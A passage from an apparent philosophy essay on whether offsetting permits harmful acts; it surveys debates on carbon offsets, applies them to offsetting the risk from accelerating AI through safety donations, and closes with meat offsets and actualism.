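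Stefánsson and Willners proposed a lottery with two bags, each holding a ball for every person in the world and some blanks. A person drawn from one bag suffers a harm, and a person drawn from the other receives a benefit. Stefánsson and Willners think there is strong moral reason not to draw from both, because the person harmed will almost never be the person who benefits. Barry and Cullity, in *Another Shake of the Bag*, reply that this mistakes the point of their example, which was to separate changing who is harmed from worsening anyone's prospect. Elson accepts the two bags as a fair model of offsetting but disagrees with Stefánsson and Willners's conclusion. Elson argues that everyone could reasonably accept the draw, because everyone has a ball in both bags and the benefit is escape from a harm of the same kind.

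The two bags are closer to what an offsetter does, because she performs two acts with separate effects. But the people in the bags still have the prospects they started with, so anyone who objects to the draw has to object to something other than added risk.

### The mercenary's vest

John and colleagues think there is something else to object to, and give the example of Carolina, a mercenary whom a repressive government has sent to kill civilians. She sees a crowd sheltering against a wall and fires several rounds almost straight up, so that they will land on the crowd about thirty seconds later. Then she realises how appalling this is and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Someone will put it on, but she doesn't know who. The vest lowers each person's risk of death by as much as her bullets raised it.

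Carolina clearly acts wrongly, even though no civilian's prospects are worse than if she had done neither. John and colleagues say her conduct has the same structure as carbon offsetting, so any principled view that condemns her must also condemn Nikita.

The example shows that leaving everyone's prospects unchanged is not always enough to make conduct permissible. Barry and Cullity can accept this, because they claimed only that some people who emit and offset impose no added risk, and allowed that such people might act wrongly for other reasons. Two such reasons are obvious in Carolina's case. She means to kill, whereas Nikita means to go on holiday. Carolina also fires before thinking of the vest, so when she pulls the trigger she worsens everyone's prospects with no plan to restore them.

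Changing the story removes both reasons. Suppose Carolina fires into the air to celebrate a birthday, knowing that a bullet will probably kill someone, and has planned all along to throw in the vest. Most people would still condemn her, so her intention cannot be the whole explanation, and John and colleagues have a point.

They also say that she would act wrongly even if the crowd numbered ten billion and the bullets' path were as tangled as that of emissions. This is less obvious, because with a crowd that large and causes that obscure, the celebrating Carolina is not very different from a pedestrian who pushes the button at a crossing and so, years later, saves some strangers and kills others. Few people condemn the pedestrian. A judgement about bullets falling on a huddled crowd is therefore weak evidence about flights, although it is good evidence that prospects are not all that matters.

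### Is there a pattern of harm to leave alone?

Elson defends offsets while accepting that they shift harm. In his example, a tornado will strike Sumaiya in 2057 if a traveller stays at home. If he flies without offsetting, Sumaiya is safe, but tornadoes strike Jessica in 2027 and Alex in 2087. If he flies and offsets, only Jessica is struck. The number of tornadoes is the same as if he had stayed at home, but the victim is Jessica instead of Sumaiya.

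Elson denies that this wrongs Jessica, partly because the traveller could not have known she would be the victim. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, calls this a poor defence. If nobody can find out whom the traveller harmed, nobody can put the harm right, which seems to add a second injustice.

Elson also denies that Sumaiya's tornado was the natural course of events. He imagines a classroom in which one of the air-conditioning units is about to explode and injure whoever is sitting beneath it. If the teacher knew which one and asked a student to move under it, he would wrong that student. If instead he does not know which unit it is and the students are playing musical chairs, someone will be hurt whether he stops the music now or in thirty seconds, and nobody has a right to either choice. Elson thinks the weather is like the second case because everybody's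 movements have already helped determine where the storms will fall.

Mintz-Woo replies that the ordinary default is not to intervene. Someone unsure whether to buy a lottery ticket would normally treat not buying as the default, however much money they had spent in the past. Elson (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms*, answers that unspent money does no harm, whereas every way of spending a day affects the weather. A better comparison is with a person who must keep her savings in one of two investment accounts that have similar expected returns but affect different strangers. Neither account is the default. Elson accepts a baseline for the level of emissions, which offsets can restore, but not for how the harm is distributed.

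He adds that his opponents would have to condemn much greener behaviour, such as making a bicycle, taking a train to Sweden, or skipping this year's conference to fly to next year's. All of these also cause emissions and change where storms occur.

Mintz-Woo agrees that it would be absurd to forbid all of this, and suggests a more moderate rule that lets people shift harm if they reduce it overall. The rule allows someone to buy a bicycle to replace a car, but not to fly and offset, because offsetting at best leaves the total harm unchanged. But as stated, the rule seems to let Nikita fly if she pays to remove seven tonnes instead of 6.2. To rule that out, Mintz-Woo could require that the shift in harm be necessary for the reduction. Nikita could pay to remove seven tonnes without flying, whereas the cyclist can't replace her car with a bicycle unless someone makes the bicycle.

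### The offset comes later

A plane emits carbon at once, but a tree takes decades to absorb the same amount. Elson concedes that if offsets work more slowly than emissions do, they raise the risk for people who live earlier and lower it for people who live later. The two groups are then like the towns in Two Rivers, so offsetting could be unjust by his own standard.

Barry and Cullity argue that the delay between emitting and offsetting can be too short to matter. They use Broome's older estimate that a lifetime's emissions take six months of life from others, and assume that emissions stay in the air for more than a thousand years. If a person's offsets take effect an average of one year after her emissions, about a thousandth of the harm remains, or about four hours of life. By their calculation, fifty years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians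 under twenty, and people accept that for convenience.

The answer depends heavily on the estimated harm from emissions and the length of the delay. In *How much harm does each of us do?*, Broome (2021) tentatively put the loss from an average American's emissions at about half a year if the world's response to climate change is moderately strong, and at six or seven years if it is very weak. At seven years, a one-year delay causes a loss of about 60 hours, which is still less than the driving. If the offset is a slow-growing woodland with a thirty-year lag, the loss is between five days and eleven weeks.

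Mintz-Woo expects lags of roughly that size from trees. He also thinks staying at home works faster than Elson supposes, because airlines adjust their prices to demand almost immediately. Elson replies that one empty seat has only a small chance of leading an airline to cancel a flight, while a tree has a much higher chance of a small effect over a long period, so it is hard to say which effect comes first in expectation.

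Stefánsson objects to judging a whole lifetime at once. A person who goes for a Sunday drive now and pays for all her offsets on her deathbed exposes people to extra risk in the meantime, and her reluctance to pay sooner does not justify it. Barry and Cullity also require offsets "at the right times", so they could accept this objection. Buying extra offsets at the end would lower the total risk, but it would protect later people rather than those who bore the risk while she waited, so the remedy is to pay early.

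### The malaria charity

Broome admitted that offsetting is a poor way to do good, but defended it as a requirement of justice. If Stefánsson is right that offsetting does not satisfy justice, people who have already emitted seem to have little reason to offset rather than give to a better charity.

By Stefánsson's figures, giving to a malaria charity saves far more years of life than spending the same money on carbon offsets. An average American emits about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas over a lifetime. Offsetting that through a cheap provider could cost $6,000 and would save others between six months and seven years of life in total. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, estimated that the Malaria Consortium saves a life for $3,000 to $5,000. The same $6,000 would therefore save one or two people, mostly small children, each of whom would gain more than 57 years.

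Seven years is not really an upper limit, since at John and colleagues' rate, 1,200 tonnes cause about 0.27 deaths, or nearly twelve years of lost life. Even on that figure, the malaria charity does roughly six to ten times as much good as offsetting. Most serious providers charge about three times the price Stefánsson assumes, which makes offsetting look worse.

Stefánsson considers the idea that whoever breaks something should fix it. If he breaks Abel's window, he can't make up for it by mending Beatrice's bicycle, because the window is Abel's and he owes Abel the repair. But nobody owns the atmosphere in that way, and emissions damage people's bodies or property, which the offset does not repair. Stefánsson grants that a person may have some reason to offset if doing so removes the expected harm she imposes on others. Because that harm is tiny for each of them, he thinks the good that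 the malaria charity does outweighs this reason.

Maheshwari (2022) disagrees in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*. Offsetting may prevent only some of the risks that a person's emissions impose on particular people, but it then still satisfies some of the specific duties she owes them. Maheshwari argues that this gives her a stronger reason to offset than she has to do more good through a charity. This answers Stefánsson only if duties owed to individuals keep most of their force when the risk to each is very small, which he denies.

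Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, agrees with Stefánsson and goes further. In his example, Jennifer's car emits a mildly carcinogenic gas that travels no more than a quarter of a mile. She takes five pleasure drives in a year through a wealthy neighbourhood, raising each resident's risk of cancer by about one in ten thousand. For $1,000 she could remove as much gas from that neighbourhood as she released, protecting the people she endangered. Berkey thinks she should instead spend the money on a poor neighbourhood, where cancer rates are 25 times as high, or on malaria. She has wronged the wealthy residents and may owe them an apology, but he thinks their claim on her money is weaker because they are better off than they would be in a just society.

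Stefánsson and Berkey take the harmful act as given and ask only where the money should go. Barry and Cullity add that if someone could have had her fun without endangering anyone, she can't excuse the danger by spending the money on a better cause. Jennifer should perhaps give the $1,000 to the malaria charity, but she should also stop driving past those houses.

By the same reasoning, the ChatGPT subscriber's $480 is harder to defend as an offset, though perhaps easier to defend as a gift. At GiveWell's prices, the money would buy five to nine years of a child's life. On Stefánsson's view, a donor who expects AI safety work to save more than that should fund it, whether or not she has a subscription to offset. If she expects it to save less, she should give the money to the malaria charity, unless the safety work protects the people she has endangered.

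### Who shares the risk from AI

With AI, the people endangered and the people protected could be the same. Suppose, as before, that a subscription adds one chance in a trillion to the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, and that a safety donation removes the same amount. If the probability was 5 per cent before, it is still 5 per cent for every person alive. Nobody's prospect is worse, so by Barry and Cullity's standard a subscriber who also donates has imposed no risk.

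On this point, offsetting AI acceleration is easier to defend than offsetting carbon. With carbon, a storm that misses Sumaiya may strike Jessica. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, though, the subscription endangers the same people the donation protects, so Stefánsson cannot object that the donation protects someone else. If her subscription does cause the disaster, its victims can still say that her donation did them no good. But each of them had the same chance of being saved by the donation as of being killed by the subscription. A catastrophe that spared half of humanity would bring back the problem of shifted harm.

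Other harms from AI fall on some people much more than on others. Suppose an engineer's work adds two chances in a billion to everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe. It also helps criminals to attack hospital computers, which adds five chances in a billion to the risk of death for patients at badly protected hospitals. Her donation funds research on controlling powerful systems, and lowers everyone's risk from the catastrophe by three in a billion. In a town of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are such patients, the changes in each person's risk, in chances per billion, would be:

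| | Each of 900 residents | Each of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Her work: catastrophe | +2 | +2 |
| Her work: hospital attacks | 0 | +5 |
| Her donation | −3 | −3 |
| Net change | −1 | +4 |

Across the whole town, the donation removes more risk than the work creates (3,000 against 2,500), so the engineer has more than offset the expected deaths. But the patients, like the first town in Two Rivers, can object that she has made their neighbours safer while putting the patients themselves at greater risk.

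She could leave nobody worse off by giving enough to lower the risk of catastrophe by seven in a billion, nearly three times the reduction needed to balance the total. This works only if a smaller chance of dying in a catastrophe can make up for a larger chance of dying in hospital. Deigan's rule would not allow it, because it requires the increase and the decrease in risk to involve the same harm. She might do better to give part of the money to hospital security.

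Lost work is harder to make up for in this way. If faster progress puts translators out of a job several years early, a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe will hardly improve their prospects overall. Elson's defence of shifted harm does not cover them either, because it relies on nobody knowing who will lose. An engineer may not know which translators will lose their jobs, but she knows that translators are more likely to lose them than plumbers are. Accidents raise a similar problem when a system is used only in some places, since people who live with a faulty system bear a risk that others do not. Berkey's argument might excuse the engineer from compensating well-paid programmers, but not hospital patients who were already badly off.

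Delay could matter more for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity could dismiss a year's lag because emissions do their harm over a thousand years. If acceleration adds danger over only ten years, spread evenly, and the research takes two years to make anyone safer, a fifth of the added risk comes before the protection. People who die in those two years, or who are too old to live much beyond them, bear the added risk and get none of the benefit. Subscription fees also take time to speed anything up, because they have to pay for new models first, and this delay shortens the gap between the added risk and the protection. A subscriber could close the gap by donating some years before she subscribes.

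## Removing a risk, stopping someone else's, and the price of an offset

An offset can protect the people an act endangered, and do so in time, yet still leave the act wrong. In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition*, Barry and Cullity (2021) argue that whether it is permissible to emit and offset depends on how the person offsets. By "permissible" they mean only that the conduct is not wrong because of the risk it imposes. In an abstract for Stockholm University's *Higher Seminar in Practical Philosophy* (2022), Barry distinguished two kinds of offsetting. *Sequestering* removes as much carbon from the air as the person put in, for example by planting trees. *Forestalling* stops other people from emitting, for example by paying them not to or by giving them more efficient stoves. Barry and Cullity hold that sequestering can make emitting permissible, but that forestalling typically cannot.

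### Three ways to go boating

Barry and Cullity reach their result by varying a case in which Meg's motorboat pollutes the river upstream of a town. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, restates the cases with numbers. One boat trip releases 100 units of toxin, enough to cause one expected death from cancer in the town.

Suppose first that Meg takes out her boat and runs an extractor that removes 100 units. Barry and Cullity compare the townspeople's prospects with what they would have been if Meg had done neither. They call this comparison the *Standard Baseline*. The prospects are the same, so Meg has imposed no risk.

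Now suppose the townspeople pay Meg to remove 100 units. She does, then goes boating and puts 100 units back. The river is as it would have been without her, but the town has not got the cleaner water it paid for. The *Moralized Baseline* is the prospect people would face if Meg did whatever she had an independent duty to do to reduce their risk, and did nothing else. She had a duty to remove the 100 units, so the comparison is with a river 100 units cleaner. Compared with that river, her trip adds one expected death.

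Finally, suppose that her neighbour Ned plans to go boating without an extractor. Meg pays him to cancel and goes boating herself. She had no duty to pay him, and the town is no worse off than if she had stayed at home, because Ned would have released the same 100 units. Barry and Cullity still think she acts wrongly. They explain why using the *Attributional Baseline*, the prospect people would face if Meg did nothing and Ned did not go boating either. By this measure, Meg adds one expected death and gets no credit for stopping Ned.

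If the river holds 1,000 units before anyone acts, the cases compare as follows:

| | Units left in the river | Standard Baseline | Moralized Baseline | Attributional Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg boats and extracts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The town pays Meg to extract, and she also boats | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Meg pays Ned to cancel, and boats | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |

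Meg's conduct passes only if it imposes no excessive risk by any of these measures. Barry and Cullity add a fourth baseline that combines the other three, for cases that mix their features.

Broome's preventive offsets work by forestalling, and he defends them by arguing that they leave the concentration of gas unchanged. If Barry and Cullity are right about Ned, leaving the concentration unchanged is not enough to defend them.

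### Who should deal with the second barrel?

Not everyone agrees about Ned. *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (Chappell, 2020) discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A woman with a barrel of toxic waste sees her neighbour about to pour his own barrel into the river. She pays him to dispose of his safely and then dumps her own in the river, which ruins a farm downstream.

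Chappell blames the neighbour, because each of them should have kept one of the two barrels out of the river. She covered the cost of one, but he contributed nothing. If he had been willing to handle his own waste, she could not have offset hers by paying him and would have found another way to get rid of it.

That last assumption matters, because if she would have dumped her barrel anyway and paid him only to ease her conscience, Chappell holds both of them responsible, though the neighbour more so. If a philanthropist would have paid the neighbour had she not, her payment made no difference to the river, and Chappell is unsure what to say about that case.

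A commenter on the post replies with a story in which a man pulls a helpless swimmer into his boat as a shark approaches, then accepts $10 to throw the swimmer back. The swimmer dies, just as if the man had never been there, but the man is plainly to blame, so "it would have happened without me" is not a sufficient defence.

But the shark story is also a problem for sequestering. The man removed a danger and then put an equal one back, which resembles Meg's use of the extractor more than her payment to Ned. He has imposed no risk by the Standard Baseline. Barry and Cullity could reply that once the swimmer was in the boat, the man had a duty to leave the swimmer there, since doing so required no sacrifice. He would then have imposed a risk by the Moralized Baseline.

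### When removing the risk is cheap

In *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, Hill argues that a reply of this kind proves too much. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired. Its owner, curious to see how it works, fires recklessly beside a crowd with the switch on. The owner knows that he will kill some people and that the switch will save the same number.

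The expected number of deaths is the same as it would have been without him, and he has not stopped anyone else from shooting, so he passes under the Standard and Attributional Baselines. He fails under the Moralized Baseline only if he already had a duty to flip the switch. If he had that duty because flipping the switch was such an easy way to save lives, then Meg had the same duty to run her extractor, and running it cannot count in her favor when she boats. If he had no such duty, he did nothing wrong according to Barry and Cullity's theory.

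They could say that the shooter acts wrongly for a reason other than risk. Hill answers that anyone could then say the same about Meg's deal with the town, or about Ned, and those cases would no longer support the baselines.

The dilemma is powerful against the boating cases, but it depends on removal being cheap. In one of Berkey's examples, Meg can remove 100 units for $100. Anyone who can save an expected life for $100 probably ought to do it, whether or not she goes boating. Carbon offsets are a much more expensive way to save lives. Baras cites a price of $210 a year to offset the average American's emissions of about 14 tonnes, or about $15 a tonne. At John and colleagues' rate of deaths per tonne, that comes to about $66,000 for each expected death prevented. Few people would say that Nikita already had a duty to pay that much, so she can still get some credit for her trees.

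Hill thinks his lifetime emissions are permissible without any offset. He would have to give up driving, many jobs and having children to avoid them, and he accepts an estimate that they shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Meg's boating is different because she could easily have fun some other way. An AI subscriber who could do the same work with a free model on her own computer is closer to Meg.

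### Raising a risk without being the killer

Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*, draws the line elsewhere. A gunslinger is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using four bullets and an eight-chamber revolver. Annie swaps the revolver for a six-chamber one, which raises Ben's risk of death from one in two to two in three. She has not raised the risk that she will kill Ben, because the gunslinger would be the one to kill him. Byrne calls this a *mere risk imposition* and thinks it wrongs Ben if he dies. But if Annie also steals one bullet, the risk returns to one in two, and Byrne judges that she has not wronged Ben even if the gunslinger shoots him dead.

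According to Byrne, offsetting prevents a wrong only when the risk is of this kind. A boater whose toxin poisons someone has wronged that person, however much toxin she extracts. A flyer only raises the risk of extreme weather, so she can prevent the wrong by capturing as much carbon as she emitted. Byrne's best guess is that this is because mere risk is like money in a bank account. We can't identify any part of Ben's risk as Annie's, so all that matters is whether his total risk is higher because of her.

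On this view, Meg may wrong someone even though she extracts, and forestalling can succeed. In an example Byrne calls speculative, Annie pays Ben $10 to have pasta instead of buying a chicken, and then buys a chicken herself. If buying a chicken is wrong only because it raises the risk that farms will rear and slaughter more chickens, Annie has acted permissibly.

Annie must both raise and lower the risk before it "manifests", which in the roulette case means before the gunslinger pulls the trigger. If she steals bullets from one gunslinger, and he fires and misses, the theft doesn't entitle her to make a second gunslinger's game more dangerous that afternoon.

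Byrne's theory depends on a distinction that is hard to draw. He tentatively suggests that a person kills if she creates the risk of death by a particular means, but not if she increases an existing risk. He admits he cannot say in general how to identify the means. John and colleagues would also deny that Nikita only increases a risk, because they think whoever presses the button on their unpredictable machine harms the person it kills.

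### What stopping Ned is worth

Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that Meg may not simply replace Ned's trip with her own, but for a different reason. Ned's trip would be wrong, and Meg is using his plan to justify a trip that would otherwise be wrong and that benefits only her. Without extractors, nobody could permissibly take a motorboat on the river, and Ned's willingness to do it anyway should not give Meg permission.

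When an extractor is available, forestalling looks less bad. Suppose Meg can remove 100 units for $100, Ned will cancel for $50, and the river already holds 1,000 units. Berkey compares three ways for her to go boating:

| | Cost to Meg | Units left in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Extract 100 units, while Ned also boats | $100 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned to cancel | $50 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned to cancel and extract 50 units | $100 | 1,050 |

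Under Barry and Cullity's test, Meg's only permissible option is to extract 100 units. The test forbids her to pay Ned and extract 50 units, because that would leave the river 50 units above the Attributional Baseline of 1,000, which amounts to half an expected death. Yet this combination costs her no more than extracting 100 units and leaves the town with less toxin. Berkey thinks any theory that permits the worse option and forbids the better one must be wrong.

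Barry and Cullity could answer that when Meg only extracts, the additional toxin is Ned's fault, whereas under the combined option 50 units are her fault. This does change who is to blame, but the rule against imposing risk is supposed to protect the townspeople, and they have every reason to prefer the combination. Berkey notes that Barry and Cullity suggest at one point that forestalling might be justified when it is needed to reduce the total risk, but their baseline rules this out.

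Under Berkey's alternative, Meg must spend at least $100, the cost of removing her whole risk by sequestering. She must spend it on whatever combination of methods lowers the town's risk most. She may pay Ned, but she may not keep the $50 she would have saved because of his bad intentions.

The two theories also seem to differ on paying for cleaner stoves, although Berkey does not discuss this. A family that cooks on a smoky stove because it can afford nothing better does no wrong. If Nikita pays for a cleaner stove, she does not take advantage of anyone's wrongdoing, so Berkey's reason for distrusting forestalling does not apply. The Attributional Baseline, as Barry and Cullity define it, excludes any risk that somebody else would have imposed, wrongly or not. Berkey's explanation seems better here because it identifies what was objectionable about the deal with Ned.

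### If everyone paid

Berkey then draws a more radical conclusion about carbon. He assumes that it is wrong to produce *luxury emissions*, those beyond what basic needs require, without offsetting them. Most people who produce luxury emissions do not offset them, which leaves the cheapest offsets, including many that work by sequestering carbon, for the few who do. If everyone who owed offsets bought them, providers would run out of cheap projects and turn to more expensive ones.

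Offsets are therefore cheap partly because other people act wrongly. Berkey thinks nobody may use the wrongdoing of others to make a risky activity cheaper, so he concludes that emitters should spend what sequestering would cost if everyone paid. He does not estimate that price, but he expects it to be dramatically higher, even though people would probably emit somewhat less if they had to pay.

If the price of a carbon offset rose from $15 to $150 a tonne, an American who emits 14 tonnes a year would have to spend $2,100 instead of $210 to offset her emissions. At today's price, $2,100 would offset 140 tonnes, ten times what she emits.

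This step is less secure than the rule about Ned. Imagine that glass is cheap because most people who break windows wrongly refuse to replace them. A boy who breaks his neighbour's window and puts in a new pane seems to have done what he owed, even though the glass would have cost him more if other people had replaced the windows they broke. He benefits from their wrongdoing but doesn't need it to justify anything, whereas Meg needs Ned's wrongful plan to justify her trip by paying him to cancel. A flyer who removes all her own carbon is more like the boy. Berkey's principle, as worded, covers both cases, so anyone who thinks the boy has paid enough has a reason to narrow it.

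### Donations that were already owed

These philosophers developed their tests for boats, guns and carbon. Applying them to AI means reasoning by analogy from those cases, which in some respects resemble AI only loosely.

Under the Standard Baseline, an AI customer or employee must compare people's prospects with what they would have been if she had neither sped up AI nor donated. Under the Moralized Baseline, she also gets no credit for giving money she already owed. Suppose an engineer promised to give a tenth of her income to AI safety and now earns $300,000 a year at an AI company. If she gives $30,000 a year, she is keeping her promise, as Meg was when she cleaned the river for the town. If she gives $40,000, only $10,000 can count as an offset.

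This differs from *additionality*, the condition that the benefit would not have happened without the payment. If the engineer would have broken her promise had she not felt guilty about the job, all $40,000 is additional, even though she already owed $30,000 of it.

But if she promises, because of the job, to give $30,000 a year for as long as she works there, her duty to pay comes from the offset itself, so it is not independent in Barry and Cullity's sense. The pledges that AI company employees have made to give away shares could therefore create either kind of duty, depending on when and why the employees made them.

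Hill's dilemma is awkward for donors who are optimistic about what AI safety donations achieve. The more lives a donor thinks $1,000 will save, the cheaper her offset looks. But if she thinks it will save several, she is like someone standing beside a $100 extractor, and she probably ought to give the $1,000 whether or not she uses AI. A donor who expects less from the money can more plausibly say she did not already owe it, but she will need to give more to offset her AI use.

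### Slowing a rival

An engineer who pays for a campaign to delay a rival company's next model can pass Broome's test, and so can a subscriber who pays another customer to cancel. Under Barry and Cullity's theory, however, both are in the same position as Meg when she pays Ned. This is still true if the engineer persuades the rival instead of paying, because the Attributional Baseline sets aside the rival's contribution however the engineer prevented it.

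Even a successful campaign to slow her own employer would count as forestalling, because it would prevent her colleagues' future work without undoing the work she had done. She could add less to the risk by working more slowly herself, but that would reduce the harm she does rather than offset it.

Chappell would be more sympathetic to her, provided that she would have refused the job if she could not offset it. Byrne might be too. A subscriber does not build or release a dangerous system herself, so she seems only to raise the risk of harm that others may cause, and she could offset that by forestalling if she acted before the catastrophe. An engineer who makes a wholly new kind of attack possible may have created a risk instead of increasing one. If so, and if Byrne's tentative suggestion is right, she could not use this defence.

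### Where safety research belongs

Some safety research is like running an extractor. For example, a tool that detects and shuts down dangerous systems already in use reduces a danger that other people have released, as the switch on Hill's gun dissolves bullets already in the air. But safety research is not sequestering in the most literal sense, because it does not withdraw an advance in AI.

Research that makes future systems safer is harder to classify. If it makes the next model from the engineer's own company less dangerous, it resembles a filter on Meg's own engine and raises no objection under any of the baselines. But much of its effect may be on models that other companies build. Suppose the engineer's work adds two chances in a billion to everyone's risk of death, and her donation pays for a testing method that makes a rival's next model less dangerous by the same amount. Nobody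 is at greater risk than if she had done nothing. But under the Attributional Baseline, we compare her actions with a situation in which the rival never imposed the risk she prevented, so her donation doesn't offset the risk she added.

Research that makes other developers' systems safer is close to forestalling. A rival developer could avoid the danger by waiting, and an engineer who thinks her own acceleration needs an offset can hardly treat the rival's as innocent. She might compare the rival to the family with the smoky stove, which would cook more cleanly if it could. The comparison is partly right, because a new testing method gives developers an option they lacked, whereas Ned always knew how to avoid polluting the river. Even if the research counts as forestalling, Berkey would let her fund it, so long as she spent enough.

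### If nothing can undo an advance

Berkey's rule sets the minimum by the cost of sequestering, but sequestering may be impossible for AI. Nobody can make researchers forget a discovery, or make a company give up what it learned from building a model. If only withdrawing an advance counts as sequestering, AI development is like a river for which extractors do not exist. Berkey concludes that nobody may go boating on such a river, because no amount of fun could justify an expected death, and that paying Ned does not make it permissible. An engineer whose work did comparable harm would have to leave her job, however much she donated.

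The same verdict applies to a subscriber only if her share of the risk is too serious for her own benefit to justify. On the earlier invented figure of 0.008 expected deaths, a subscription causes an expected loss of about 2,800 hours of life if each victim loses forty years. That is far more than the 80 hours that Barry and Cullity attribute to a lifetime's driving. If the added risk were a thousand times smaller, the expected loss would be about three hours, and she might not need an offset.

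The rule can also be applied less literally. The townspeople object to the toxin because it causes cancer, and people object to AI acceleration, on the assumption made here, because it makes a catastrophe more likely. If the goal is to remove danger instead of speed, then work that protects people from systems already in use can serve as the extractor, and it has a price. Suppose that $2,000 of such work would cancel the danger from a subscription, and that a campaign to slow rival companies would do the same for $500. The subscriber would have to spend $2,000, but she could give it all to the campaign and might remove four times the danger she added. This seems closer to the purpose of Berkey's rule, although it requires her to estimate the danger in both cases.

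His full-participation price could also work differently for AI. Each tonne of carbon needs its own removal, so the price rises as more people buy, but a research result can protect everyone at once. If a $10 billion research programme would cancel the danger added by 100 million subscribers, the full-participation price would be $100 each. If only one subscriber paid, though, her $100 might achieve almost nothing, and the people she endangered would still bear the risk. She would have to pay the full-participation price or the current cost of offsetting her own risk, whichever was higher, and for research the cost of offsetting her own risk could be far more than she could afford.

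## Meat offsets and the animal that gains nothing

Jeff, Foerster's lapsed vegetarian, eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities. The money may get hens more space on some other farm, but it does nothing for the animals that suffer because he buys meat, whereas Meg's extractor cleans the river she pollutes. Anyone who thinks the donation makes Jeff's meals permissible has to accept that helping one animal can make up for harming another.

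### How buying a steak harms a cow

Amanda Askell, one of John's co-authors, discussed meat offsets earlier in a blog post, *Can we offset immorality?* (2016). She points out that eating a steak does nothing to the cow it came from, which is already dead. The harm comes through demand, because farmers who sell more beef raise more cattle.

A single purchase usually changes nothing, because shops order in bulk. Suppose a supermarket orders chickens in batches of 1,000, and each purchase has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering another order. On average, each purchase then adds one chicken. The true figure is somewhat lower, because extra demand raises the price and other customers buy less. One estimate for eggs is that farms produce 0.91 fewer for each egg a shopper gives up.

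If the customer had not bought the steak, the extra cow would never have lived, so it would not have had a better life. Foerster counts an event as harmful if it makes things go worse for someone than they would otherwise have gone. By that definition, buying the steak harms the cow only if its life is worse for it than no life at all, which is easier to believe of a hen in a cramped cage than of a cow that spends most of its life on grass.

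This also makes it hard to apply to meat Barry and Cullity's defence of carbon offsets, which relies on leaving nobody's prospects worse. Jeff causes an extra animal to exist, and since that animal had no prospects before, no donation can restore them.

### Can one hen's cage pay for another's?

Foerster argues that Kantian ethics leaves little room for offsets. It forbids treating anyone merely as a means, and the good a person does elsewhere does not change whether a particular act does that. Kant's rule is about persons, but a defender of animal rights can argue the same for hens. If a hen lives in a cage because Jeff buys eggs, freeing another hen does not make up for the wrong done to the caged hen.

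Foerster finds one small exception, which is that a person can make up for failing to help one individual by helping another. Kant thought that people must help others sometimes but not always, so someone who failed to help Ben may have done nothing wrong if she helped Gail. Jeff could therefore make up for ignoring a charity's appeal last year, but not for paying someone to cage a hen.

A defender of Jeff could reply that he hasn't chosen a victim. When he buys a chicken, nobody can tell which bird will suffer for it or ever find out which birds farmers reared because of him. But John and colleagues' example of a machine that picks its victim at random seems to undermine this defence, since whoever presses the button still wrongs somebody.

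The reply is also weaker for meat than for flights. Elson could say that storms will strike somewhere whatever a traveller does, and that nobody is entitled to a particular pattern of storms. But if Jeff doesn't eat meat, the expected number of animals on farms falls, and no other animal replaces the missing one. The harm is also part of what Jeff pays for when he buys the body of an animal that a farmer raised and killed for him, whereas the harm from a flight is a side effect.

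### Why help animals at all?

Askell imagines a person who eats a steak, causing 10 units of expected harm, and donates $50 to an animal charity, which does 50 units of good. She would otherwise have spent the money on trainers. She forces a trade in which some future cow loses and other animals gain more. Askell thinks most views based on justice might reject such trades, but a view that considers only harms and benefits could plausibly allow them.

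Suppose a charity that helps people could do the same 50 units of good for $30. If the first trade is acceptable because it leaves the world better off, this one is too, and it costs less. The future cow gets nothing from either trade, and Askell sees no reason why the beneficiary should resemble the victim.

The argument can also run in the other direction. Someone who is sure that a gift to a human charity can't excuse eating a steak might conclude that a gift to an animal charity can't either. John and colleagues reject this inference because of the signal a matching gift sends. That may be a good reason for Jeff to choose an animal charity, but the signal doesn't help the animals he has harmed unless it changes how people treat them.

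Foerster suggests that a donation might have to address a similar harm to remove an act's wrongness, but not to remove its blameworthiness. Jeff's gift to a malaria charity could then count in his favour without making his meals permissible.

### Skipping the steak and giving anyway

Jeff could avoid meat and still give the $200, so a theory that requires the best available option forbids him from eating meat. This is a strong objection to offsetting, and Askell expects it to be the main one.

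Askell replies that such a theory also forbids skipping the steak and keeping the $50. A vegetarian who does this does less good than the donor who eats steak, whose two acts together leave the world 40 units better off. The point is a fair warning to complacent vegetarians, but it does not make eating the steak permissible.

Askell also defends actualism, using the example of a teacher who has papers to grade tonight. The teacher's friends invite her to the cinema, but she knows that if she goes, she will fall asleep before grading them. A possibilist would tell her to go, because she could still grade the papers afterwards, while an actualist would tell her to stay at home, because she wouldn't. Askell finds the possibilist's advice implausible, and so doubts the objection that the customer could have skipped the steak and donated anyway.

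But someone can accept actualism in the cinema case and reject it in the steak case. In the cinema case, the teacher has to plan around her own weakness so that she does her duty, whereas in the steak case the customer can use her own unwillingness to give as a reason to do harm.

John and colleagues allow that actualism could permit offsets of any kind, but only in unusual circumstances. They imagine a miser who will give to charity only if he first behaves badly and feels guilty. For actualism to permit his offset, he must be nearly certain of this and unable simply to give the money now. Most people who offset can donate in a few minutes, whether or not they plan to eat meat.

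This creates a problem for people who pay in advance, as flyers should if they want to leave no one at risk in the meantime. If Jeff gives his $200 in January, the charity has the money in February whether or not he eats meat, so eating it only does harm. His meals are excusable under actualism only while a donation still depends on them.

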